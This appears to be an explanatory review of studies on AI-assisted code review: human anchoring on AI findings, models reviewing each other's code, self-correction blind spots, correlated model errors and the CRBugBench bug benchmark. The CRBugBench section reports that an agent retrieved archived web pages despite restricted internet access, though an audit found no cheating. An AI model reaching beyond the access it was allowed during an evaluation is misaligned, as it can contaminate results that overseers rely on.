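### What changes when a reviewer starts from an AI's findings

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the same arrangement on professional developers, with a less encouraging result. The 29 participants averaged 11 years of programming experience. They reviewed small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, while software recorded over 50 hours of their work. The researchers had planted 48 issues in the programs. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs.

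Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition: without help, starting from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), or starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote the reviews for the third condition themselves but told participants they were generated automatically, to see how people would behave with a near-perfect tool.

| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Near-perfect review |
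|---|---|---|---|
| issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The ChatGPT reviews made the final reviews longer without uncovering more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, additional issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and additional issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments praised a method's logic and suggested explaining code that was already clear, but ChatGPT missed a bug that made a converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

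The developers kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's points. Apart from those points, they reported about 4.7 issues per review, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone. Some of that drop is natural, because they didn't need to repeat issues ChatGPT had already reported. But the share of planted issues they found stayed at 50%, even though ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. If the developers had found their usual half and added what ChatGPT had caught among the rest, they would have reached about 70%, assuming that their misses were unrelated to ChatGPT's.

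Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review anchored the developers, who concentrated on the places it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. The line counts support this, because individual reviewers commented on about as much code in every condition, but those with an AI review tended to choose the same lines as each other. If a team shows two reviewers the same AI findings before they start, it may therefore lose much of the benefit of the second reviewer.

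Neither the AI reviews nor the near-perfect one saved time. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The longer average times in the table could be due to chance, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large time saving than for a slowdown. The small differences in confidence were not significant either.

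The main result is also uncertain because each condition had only 24 reviews. The ChatGPT review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from roughly half the odds to double. The researchers call for replications. Even so, Yang and colleagues cited the experiment in 2026 as a caution against over-trusting AI reviews.

An earlier study by Spadini and colleagues suggests that comments need not narrow a reviewer's search. According to a summary by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers who were shown an existing comment about a bug did not overlook bugs of other kinds, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The comment also reminded them to look for a type of bug that developers usually neglect. One possible explanation for the difference is that a page of detailed findings can look like a finished review, while a single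 comment is obviously incomplete.

In both experiments from 2024, the person and the AI together ended up close to the level of the AI review they started from, which helps reconcile the two results. CriticGPT found more than the contractors, so its reviews helped them find more. ChatGPT's reviews caught slightly less than the developers would have found alone, so they added nothing. People given the near-perfect reviews reached nearly 100%. If this pattern holds, today's stronger models should help assisted reviewers find more bugs, but mainly because the models find them, and the human reviewer's own contribution could remain small.

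Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the person has finished their own. This would not save time, but it would keep the person's search independent. Eye-tracking research offers some support for reading the code first. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two experiments in which reviewers who spent longer initially reading through the whole code found the defect sooner. Reviewers who are given a list of AI findings can be tempted to skip that initial reading.

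Hiding AI output until someone wants it can also prevent extra work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024 of a tool that drafted code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see these drafts spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work too. In a second trial, Meta collapsed the drafts by default for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared.

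### Owners of the code and newer models

The experiments that counted bugs used outsiders and small pieces of code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) studied reviews under conditions closer to ordinary work. Ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar, four of them from the team that owned the code, each reviewed two of the company's pull requests with help from an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant could search the repository and read the original request.

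For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked a question. The researchers chose this second design partly because of Tufano and colleagues' findings on anchoring. Most participants preferred to get the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control of the review.

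Several participants worried about relying too much on the assistant. One said that its suggestions might "color" their view and cause them to miss something else. As an alternative, the same developer described getting a summary, looking for issues alone and then asking the assistant whether there were any more. This is close to what Tufano and colleagues recommend. But the WirelessCar researchers collected opinions and did not count bugs, so the study does not establish which order works best, or whether the owners were less prone to anchoring than the outsiders.

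Experiments from 2026 have mostly examined how people treat code they believe an AI wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. They tended to abandon their chosen fix after learning that a language model had written it, regardless of its technical merit. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as written by an AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the code with this label but did not scrutinize it more closely.

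A reviewer who is suspicious of a change because an agent wrote it may still accept another agent's assessment of what is wrong with it. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study knew that the reviews they were given came from ChatGPT and kept most of the points anyway.

Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, have piloted an experiment comparing people fixing security flaws with and without a language model, using hidden tests to catch fixes that only appear to work. The full experiment will measure repair rather than review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of over-reliance on AI, fatigue and loss of skill among reviewers as research that is still needed.

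The most important missing experiment would measure how many serious bugs experienced developers find when reviewing changes to their own code base, with and without a current model. These developers might resist anchoring because they already know where the code is fragile. They might also become complacent more easily if months of mostly correct findings have taught them to trust the tool. Records of historical bugs show what code owners missed, but not what they would have caught with an agent's help.

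Reviewers who are used to working without AI may become hard to find. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of 2,590 respondents had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

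## Experiments in which one agent writes and another reviews

When agents do both the writing and the reviewing, researchers can run the same task with and without a review and use hidden tests to check which versions work. In one comparison from July 2026, adding a review raised the share of working programs by 18 percentage points when one agent wrote and another reviewed, but lowered it by 9 points when the two swapped roles. Much of that difference comes from the quality of the drafts before review.

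### The arithmetic of a reviewer that can rewrite

A reviewer that edits code can repair a wrong draft or break a right one. If p is the share of the writer's drafts that already work, f the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of working drafts that it breaks, then

net gain = (1 − p)f − pb

Suppose the writing agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and the reviewer fixes half of the wrong programs and breaks 5% of the right ones. The review then fixes 15 programs and breaks 3.5, which raises the success rate by 11.5 percentage points. If the writing agent gets 95 tasks right, the same reviewer fixes 2.5 programs and breaks 4.75, which lowers the success rate by 2.25 points.

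A review therefore raises the pass rate only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p). If the writer's pass rate is 70%, a reviewer that can rewrite drafts has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a right one. At a pass rate of 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as likely.

### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured all these quantities for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool. They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

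| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Pass rate | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% | 0.001 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 0.022 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 0.046 |

The p-values come from McNemar tests, which use only the tasks where the reviewed and unreviewed versions had different outcomes. The researchers adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons.

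Claude fixed 79% of Codex's wrong drafts and broke 6% of the correct ones, for a gain of 18.1 points. By the formula, a reviewer with the same rates would gain only 1.3 points on drafts with Claude's pass rate of 91.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having many wrong drafts to fix.

The starting point explains only part of the result. If Codex had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have lowered Claude's pass rate by about one point, but it lowered it by 8.6 points. Codex fixed a smaller share of Claude's wrong drafts than of its own, perhaps because a stronger writer's remaining mistakes are harder to find, and it broke correct drafts more often (12% against 7%). Claude had only ten wrong drafts, so the difference in the share fixed is very uncertain.

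Xiang and colleagues compared the two mixed pairings directly and found no significant difference (adjusted p = 0.144), so their results don't establish that Claude should always be the reviewer. Claude reviewing Codex passed 13 tasks that Codex reviewing Claude failed, and the reverse happened on five. Claude with no review passed 106 tasks, more than either mixed pairing, so a team with access to both models had the simpler option of using Claude alone.

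The team also read some of the changed programs. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for computing a moving median with one that failed. In another, Codex reviewed its own draft and deleted a check that protected an edge case. The helpful reviews tended to repair one detail and leave the rest alone. One of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues inspected only representative cases, so the number of such trivial fixes is unknown.

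The reviewer's prompt may have encouraged needless rewriting, because it required a finished program every time and did not have the reviewer first decide whether any change was needed. The contest problems also call for only short, self-contained programs. A reviewer that can run tests in a real repository might fix more errors and introduce fewer new ones.

When Codex reviewed its own drafts, the net gain was 15 working programs. When Claude reviewed them, it was 21. A second pass by the same model therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and using a stronger reviewer from another company added six more working programs.

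### Same-model teams with a critic

In Qiu and Gill's tests, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, adding a reviewer in a separate model call did not change the pass rate on LiveCodeBench. Only the two more elaborate arrangements, the MARS panel and Adversarial Review with its critic, did better than no review.

| Arrangement | All 105 tasks | 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| no review | 77% | 35 |
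| the writer criticises its own code | 77% | 35 |
| one reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| two independent reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 |

The paper's text reports 85% and 43 hard tasks for MARS, which contradicts its table. The table is probably right, because the text also puts Adversarial Review five points ahead of MARS.

The five-point lead over MARS amounts to about five of the 105 programs. Qiu and Gill report no confidence intervals, but a pass rate near 80% on 105 tasks has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. The ten-point lead over no review is more persuasive.

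They also tested the protocol on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where an agent has to find the fault in a repository and write a patch that passes hidden tests. Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of the issues, MARS 72.6% and the agent without review 71.6%. Adversarial Review therefore solved 18 more issues than the agent without review, but this lead could be due to chance, depending on how many issues only one of the two solved. If there were only 40 such issues, a lead of 18 would be strong evidence that the protocol helped, but if there were 150, chance could easily produce it. The published results include neither this number nor the number of patches the reviews broke.

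These gains might come from the structure of the argument between reviewer and critic or from the extra computation, but not from a stronger reviewer or a different model's knowledge, because every agent was the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, the protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent, and Qiu and Gill did not test how well that agent would do if it used as many tokens on more attempts.

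### A second session or a second model

Another approach is to count the errors each reviewer reports, without letting it change anything. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) did this with 30 artifacts containing 150 planted errors, which came from Song's earlier test of fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the artifacts. The experiment, published in October, added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 900 review sessions.

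As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference is not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, below the 27.1% that Claude scored when it reviewed its work in the original conversation, so using a different model was evidently not enough to improve the review.

The models found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, or 41.2% of the 85 errors that at least one of them found. Across all runs, this overlap averaged 52.2% between two fresh Claude sessions and 46.1% between a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

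Song then compared pairs of reviews, with every reviewer seeing only the artifact:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude, in separate fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair's 14-point lead over two Claude reviews is significant (adjusted p = 0.006), but its lead of about 4 points over two GPT-5.4 reviews is not (p = 0.18). The second comparison covers only 29 artifacts because one GPT-5.4 session failed. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors in those artifacts. Most of the 14-point lead could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material, and only a small part from mixing models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer caught two more errors, raising the total from 56.7% to 58.0%.

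For code alone, the order of the single reviewers was reversed, with Claude in a fresh session scoring an F1 of 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scoring 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted bugs but also reported more issues that matched none of them. Every outside model beat Claude on the technical documents, so the overall averages are of little use for judging a pure code review. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each category has only ten artifacts.

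An outside model can also be wrong about things the writer gets right. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, these findings falsely claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. The figure is approximate because it comes from a keyword search.

The records behind the experiment are weaker than its size suggests. Song lists these problems openly:

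- The Claude reviews survive only as summaries that another Claude session wrote down, without the original output. In the run that Song excluded, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files.
- The software that matched findings to planted errors could give credit for naming the right line, even if the explanation was wrong. Nobody checked its accuracy by hand.
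- The answer key was in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the software may have undercounted Claude's findings.
- Claude found 56 errors in its first run but only 37 and 29 in the other two. The main comparison uses the first run.

Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The advantage of mixed pairs seems fairly stable, but the estimate of its exact size is not very reliable.

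### Why models miss their own mistakes

The idea that a model needs an outside reviewer goes back to research on self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. Where the results got worse, the models had changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

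*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that the quality of feedback limits how well models repair code. Models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained only modestly from repairing their own programs once the compute used for repairs was counted. Feedback from a stronger model helped a weaker one considerably. Replacing GPT-4's own feedback with an experienced programmer's increased the number of successfully repaired programs 1.58-fold. These models are obsolete, but the finding about feedback fits the 2026 results for Claude and Codex.

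One explanation for poor feedback is that a model can recognise a mistake but does not look for it in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by planting the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The self-correction blind spot measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

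A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own answer instead of a user's message. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. A model with that blind spot that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only 28.4% of the same errors in its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

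The cause seems to be that the training examples rarely showed anyone noticing and correcting a mistake midway. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models learn from material full of such corrections, so the 64.5% figure should not be applied to current coding agents. The planted errors were also mostly in arithmetic and mathematics. When Tsui showed models errors that models had made naturally, as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so presenting them as a user's did not help with most natural mistakes.

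The best evidence on code comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026), in which models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers measured the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Random ratings would score 0.5. Ratings in a fresh context scored 0.99, compared with 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the conversation and 0.89 when it did so in the same response as the patch. In the latter two cases, the models rated patches too highly, mainly those that were wrong.

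The drop disappeared when the patch in the conversation had actually come from another model, so the layout of the prompt alone does not explain it. In a related test on insecure code, letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias. These results are a good reason to start a fresh session before asking for a verdict. But the score of 0.99 in a fresh session suggests that the faulty patches were easy to recognise, and ordinary code review is much harder. Khullar and colleagues also tested only single patches, not long working sessions.

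Having a model review its work in a new conversation does not remove all self-preference, because the model may still find its own way of solving a problem convincing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models judge answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Checking helped least when models judged their own answers and most when they judged answers from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the checker accepted a wrong one.

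Their results also suggest why Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing itself. Newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Another check by the same model then finds little more. Xiang and colleagues propose the same explanation for Claude, which took more than twice as long as Codex to write a draft. The explanation is still a guess for both models, since neither experiment looked at what Claude or Codex did internally.

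### Blind spots that different models share

Different companies train their models on overlapping material, so using another company's model as the reviewer may remove fewer blind spots than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Code review differs from a multiple-choice test because a reviewer can miss a bug for many reasons, but the trend suggests that two top models may catch fewer of each other's errors than people hope.

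Larger panels run into the same limit. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models judging about 1,000 language questions had the statistical value of only 2.2 independent judges. The calculation divides the number of judges k by a factor that grows with the average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 between their errors are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

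What matters for a pair of code reviewers is how often both miss the same bug. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for overlapping errors. If the reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bugs, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two reviewers each miss half of the bugs and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, together they miss 34%. Replacing one with an equally accurate reviewer that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 31.5%. Replacing one with a reviewer that misses only 30%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to about 23%. In this example, the more accurate reviewer reduces missed bugs several times as much as the less correlated one.

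The example uses the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from the same family and between models from different families. They tested 15 open models on simple factual claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Although code is very different from simple claims, Song's counts imply a similar correlation of about 0.31, with Claude and GPT-5.4 both missing 65 of the 150 planted errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%.

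*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the only large test of shared failures that includes programs checked by running them. All the models in the pool failed the same 7.9% of coding tasks, so a system that picks one of their answers, whether by voting or by sending each task to a suitable model, could solve at most 92.1%. In practice, combining models rarely beat the best single one, because there was no good way to tell which model was right. A reviewer that rewrites code can exceed the 92.1% limit, since it can produce a program that none of the models would have written alone, but it still has to notice that something is wrong.

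### Different model, fresh session or stronger reviewer

Of the three explanations, a stronger reviewer has the best support. It explains the 2023 self-repair results and is consistent with both the difference between Claude and Codex in 2026 and the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Song's experiment. The arithmetic of shared errors also supports it. The evidence is indirect, because in each experiment on code the stronger reviewer was also a different model from the writer.

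The case for reviewing in a fresh session is narrower. In Khullar and colleagues' test, a fresh session improved models' ratings of their own patches, but Song's earlier work did not show that it works better than a single self-review. It is a sensible default because it requires no other model, but it cannot supply knowledge that the writer lacks.

The code experiments show at most a modest benefit from simply using a different model as the reviewer. Two models find partly different bugs, so using both makes sense when missing a bug would have serious consequences and someone can check the extra findings. Replacing a strong reviewer with a weaker one from another company is harder to justify, especially if the weaker one can rewrite the code.

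To separate these effects, an experiment would need two equally strong models that each review their own and the other's drafts, in both the original conversation and a fresh session. None of the studies does this. If a team's writer is already the best model available, the team has no stronger reviewer, and feedback from outside the models, such as the results of running the code, may be more useful than another model's review.

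## Tests on code changes with known bugs

Contest problems and planted errors are a poor guide to how many bugs an agent would catch in ordinary work. Researchers therefore give agents old pull requests from real projects and compare the findings with what is already known about the code. Some benchmarks count how many of the original reviewers' comments an agent repeats, and others count how many confirmed bugs it finds. In tests from March 2026, review agents repeated roughly a fifth to a third of human comments, while Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) found 71.9% of the confirmed bugs in a test of 1,000 changes.

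### Matching what human reviewers wrote

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 100 pull requests from the benchmark that Qiu and Gill also used. The best model, DeepSeek V3, raised 31.2% of the issues that people had raised. Kumar concludes that AI review is still far below expert human performance, but did not test any people, and instead assumes that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the same issues. Kumar cites Bacchelli and Bird for this range, but they surveyed developers and sorted comments, and did not test anyone on known issues.

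*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns 234 human review comments into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. A coding agent revises the code according to the review tool's comments, and the tool gets credit if the test then passes. Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools passed. The paper lists human reviewers at 100% only because every test came from a human comment.

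Both benchmarks treat the human comments as a complete list of what is wrong. In the free-shipping example, an agent that reported only the coupon bug would score zero, because the colleague had missed it.

Kumar reduces this problem by labelling correct observations that no person made as "plausible" instead of "fabricated", but these observations still don't count towards detection. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments by hand and judged 77 (84%) useful. The sample covers only six pull requests, but it suggests that a tool with a low match rate can still make mostly useful comments.

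A test can also be stricter than a colleague. In one pull request, the human reviewer wanted to replace a database field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code warned about the same limit but suggested raising it, and failed because the test checked for the name of the unlimited field type. About 82% of the tests inspect the source code like this instead of running it.

Many unmatched comments are wrong, though. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unmatched comments about how the software behaves, all from a tool running Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attributed 48% to misunderstanding the surrounding code, 17% to treating any large change as a risk and 16% to vagueness. Their list has no category for valid findings that people had missed, and they may have overlooked some because they were looking for the causes of errors. Zhang's team, by contrast, counted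 any comment that suggested an improvement as useful. The share of valid findings among unmatched comments is therefore unclear.

Zeng and colleagues also found that GPT-5 (2025) identified 35.9% of all the changes human reviewers had requested, but 65.0% of those that affected the software's behaviour. Most of the other requests concerned matters such as code organisation or a different way of solving the problem, on which human reviewers often disagree. A low match rate with human reviewers may therefore reflect different preferences more than missed bugs.

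AACR-Bench tries to make its answer key more complete by adding valid AI comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the issues in that key when running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max. Yang and colleagues object that such a key still omits bugs that both the original reviewers and the models missed.

### How CRBugBench collected its bugs

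Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark of confirmed bugs with 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large private repositories at one company. Human reviewers pointed out the bugs in half of the public tasks before the merge, and developers discovered the rest afterward.

| Stage | Bugs caught before merge | Bugs found after merge |
|---|---|---|
| starting material | 1,436,120 review discussions | 195,075 pull requests labelled as fixes |
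| after automatic filters | 472,039 discussions | 57,725 fixes with a described issue |
| after sampling and filtering by a model | 865 bugs | 10,784 fixes |
| after tracing each fix to the change that caused the bug | not needed | 8,846 pairs |
| after limiting each repository to 12 pairs and checking them with models | not needed | 689 bugs |
| final tasks | 500 | 500 |

The software traces each fix to the earlier pull request that last changed the lines the fix altered. This can lead to the wrong change. If a developer fixed the coupon bug by editing the checkout page, for example, the trace would lead to the last edit of that page instead of to the free-shipping change. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the traced lines had introduced the bug, which cut 1,168 pairs to 736. Because the check can remove a wrong pair but cannot find the right one, the benchmark may contain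 too few bugs that were fixed somewhere other than where they were introduced.

The researchers inspected 40 of the collected bugs by hand and found that 37 were real defects a reviewer could have detected from the available context. With a sample this small, the true share could be from 80% to 97%.

Each agent received the repository without its later history, and the researchers restricted internet access to keep agents from looking up the fix. Opus 5 still retrieved about 25 archived web pages during one review. An AI-assisted audit found no cheating.

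Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then judged whether each finding described the known bug, and the majority decided. Their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 40. Using models from three companies also limits the effect of any judge that favours models from its own family.

### What the agents found

All the agents in the table ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with its standard review prompt.

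| Model | Caught before merge, recall@5 | Found after merge, recall@5 | Average recall@5 | Average recall@1 | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | 29.9% | 3.1 |

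The share of bugs found in the top five findings rose by 24 percentage points between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July, but the share found in the top finding rose by only 6. Opus 5 lists almost three times as many findings per review, so much of its lead comes from bugs it ranks second to fifth. A team that reads only the first comment would therefore notice much less progress than one that reads five.

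CRBugBench did not measure precision. Each task has one known bug, and Opus 5 makes about six findings per review. About one finding in eight matches the known bug, assuming no two findings describe the same bug. The others could be real bugs, minor remarks or mistakes. These results cannot rule out that Opus 5 gained recall partly by raising more false alarms.

The agents did worse on the private repositories, where recall fell by up to 25.5% (probably percentage points, which the paper often writes as "%"). Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public repositories, but this difference explains only a fifth of the gap in recall. The private repositories are also much larger, averaging more than 100,000 source files compared with about 3,000, and reviewing them takes more specialised knowledge. Models may also have seen some of the public code and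 its later fixes in training, which would inflate the public scores. A company with a large private code base would therefore probably catch less than 71.9% of its bugs.

CRBugBench also tests only one review of one version of each code change. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,269 tasks that follow changes through several rounds of comments and revisions, as in ordinary team review.

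### Where the human figure comes from

Yang and colleagues report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The human figure follows from how the researchers chose the tasks, so comparing it with the agent's doesn't show which is better at finding bugs. The benchmark has 1,000 bugs, of which 500 were included because people had caught them and 500 because people had missed them.

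The combined figure comes from the same arithmetic. People and Opus 5 together catch 100% of the bugs in the first half and 64.2% of those in the second, and the average is 82.1%. If h is the share of bugs in the test that people had caught, then

people alone = h

Opus 5 alone = 0.796h + 0.642(1 − h)

both = h + 0.642(1 − h)

A different mix of tasks would have changed the result without any change in how well people or the agent review:

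| Bugs people had caught | Bugs people had missed | People alone | Opus 5 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 800 | 200 | 80% | 76.5% | 92.8% |
| 200 | 800 | 20% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Human reviewers do better in the comparison if they caught more than about 76% of the bugs in the test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% results from how the benchmark was built. In a footnote, they defend the even split by saying that they observed similar numbers of bugs before the merge (49.7%) and after it (50.3%), but they do not explain how they counted. Any such count depends on the filters and omits undiscovered bugs. Human reviewers also found about half of the planted bugs in earlier experiments, but this is a coincidence and does not support the 50% here.

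Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the original developers and reviewers had missed, so adding it to human review could have prevented many of them. But its top five findings did not include 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught, so a team that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 5 would have let those through.

Even the gain from combining human and agent review is uncertain, because the 82.1% figure depends on people still catching everything they caught without an agent. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who started from an AI review searched less in other parts of the code. The original reviewers also may not have looked closely at every change where they are counted as missing a bug, since the changes were selected without checking how thorough the reviews were.

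### Why agents miss bugs

Agents usually open the faulty file but often fail to diagnose the bug. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews, reported a problem in it in 80.2% and diagnosed the bug correctly in 56.2%. In 24% of reviews, more than half of the failures, they reported a problem in the faulty file but gave the wrong diagnosis. Opus 5 did better, reporting a problem in the faulty file in 91.9% of reviews and diagnosing the bug correctly in 75%.

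Better search tools would therefore fix only a small part of the problem. The agent has usually read the relevant code but does not work out what goes wrong. Running the code can show this. In one review, Opus 5 installed the development tools, built part of the project and proved that the published program would lack a file it needed. Agents seldom go this far, and some stop early. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews had ended by turn 17, compared with turn 35 for Opus 5.

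Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of a change or bug affects the odds of detection, holding the others constant. An odds ratio below 1 means the agent is less likely to find the bug. The last column shows each ratio's effect on a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 60% chance of finding.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| the diff is larger by one standard deviation (on a log scale) | 0.591 | 47% |
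| the change includes one more kind of file, such as tests or configuration | 0.795 | 54% |
| the change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| the bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.454 | 41% |
| the bug is severe | 1.906 | 74% |
| the bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 80% |

The programming language and the size of the repository had no significant effect. The significant results are associations, not proven causes, but some have plausible explanations. For example, an agent reviewing a bug fix may focus on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. The results also suggest that splitting a large, mixed change into smaller ones would help agents, as it seems to help people.

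Agents also trust what the author says about the code, so they can miss the author's honest mistakes. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, a code comment and the pull request's description both said what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

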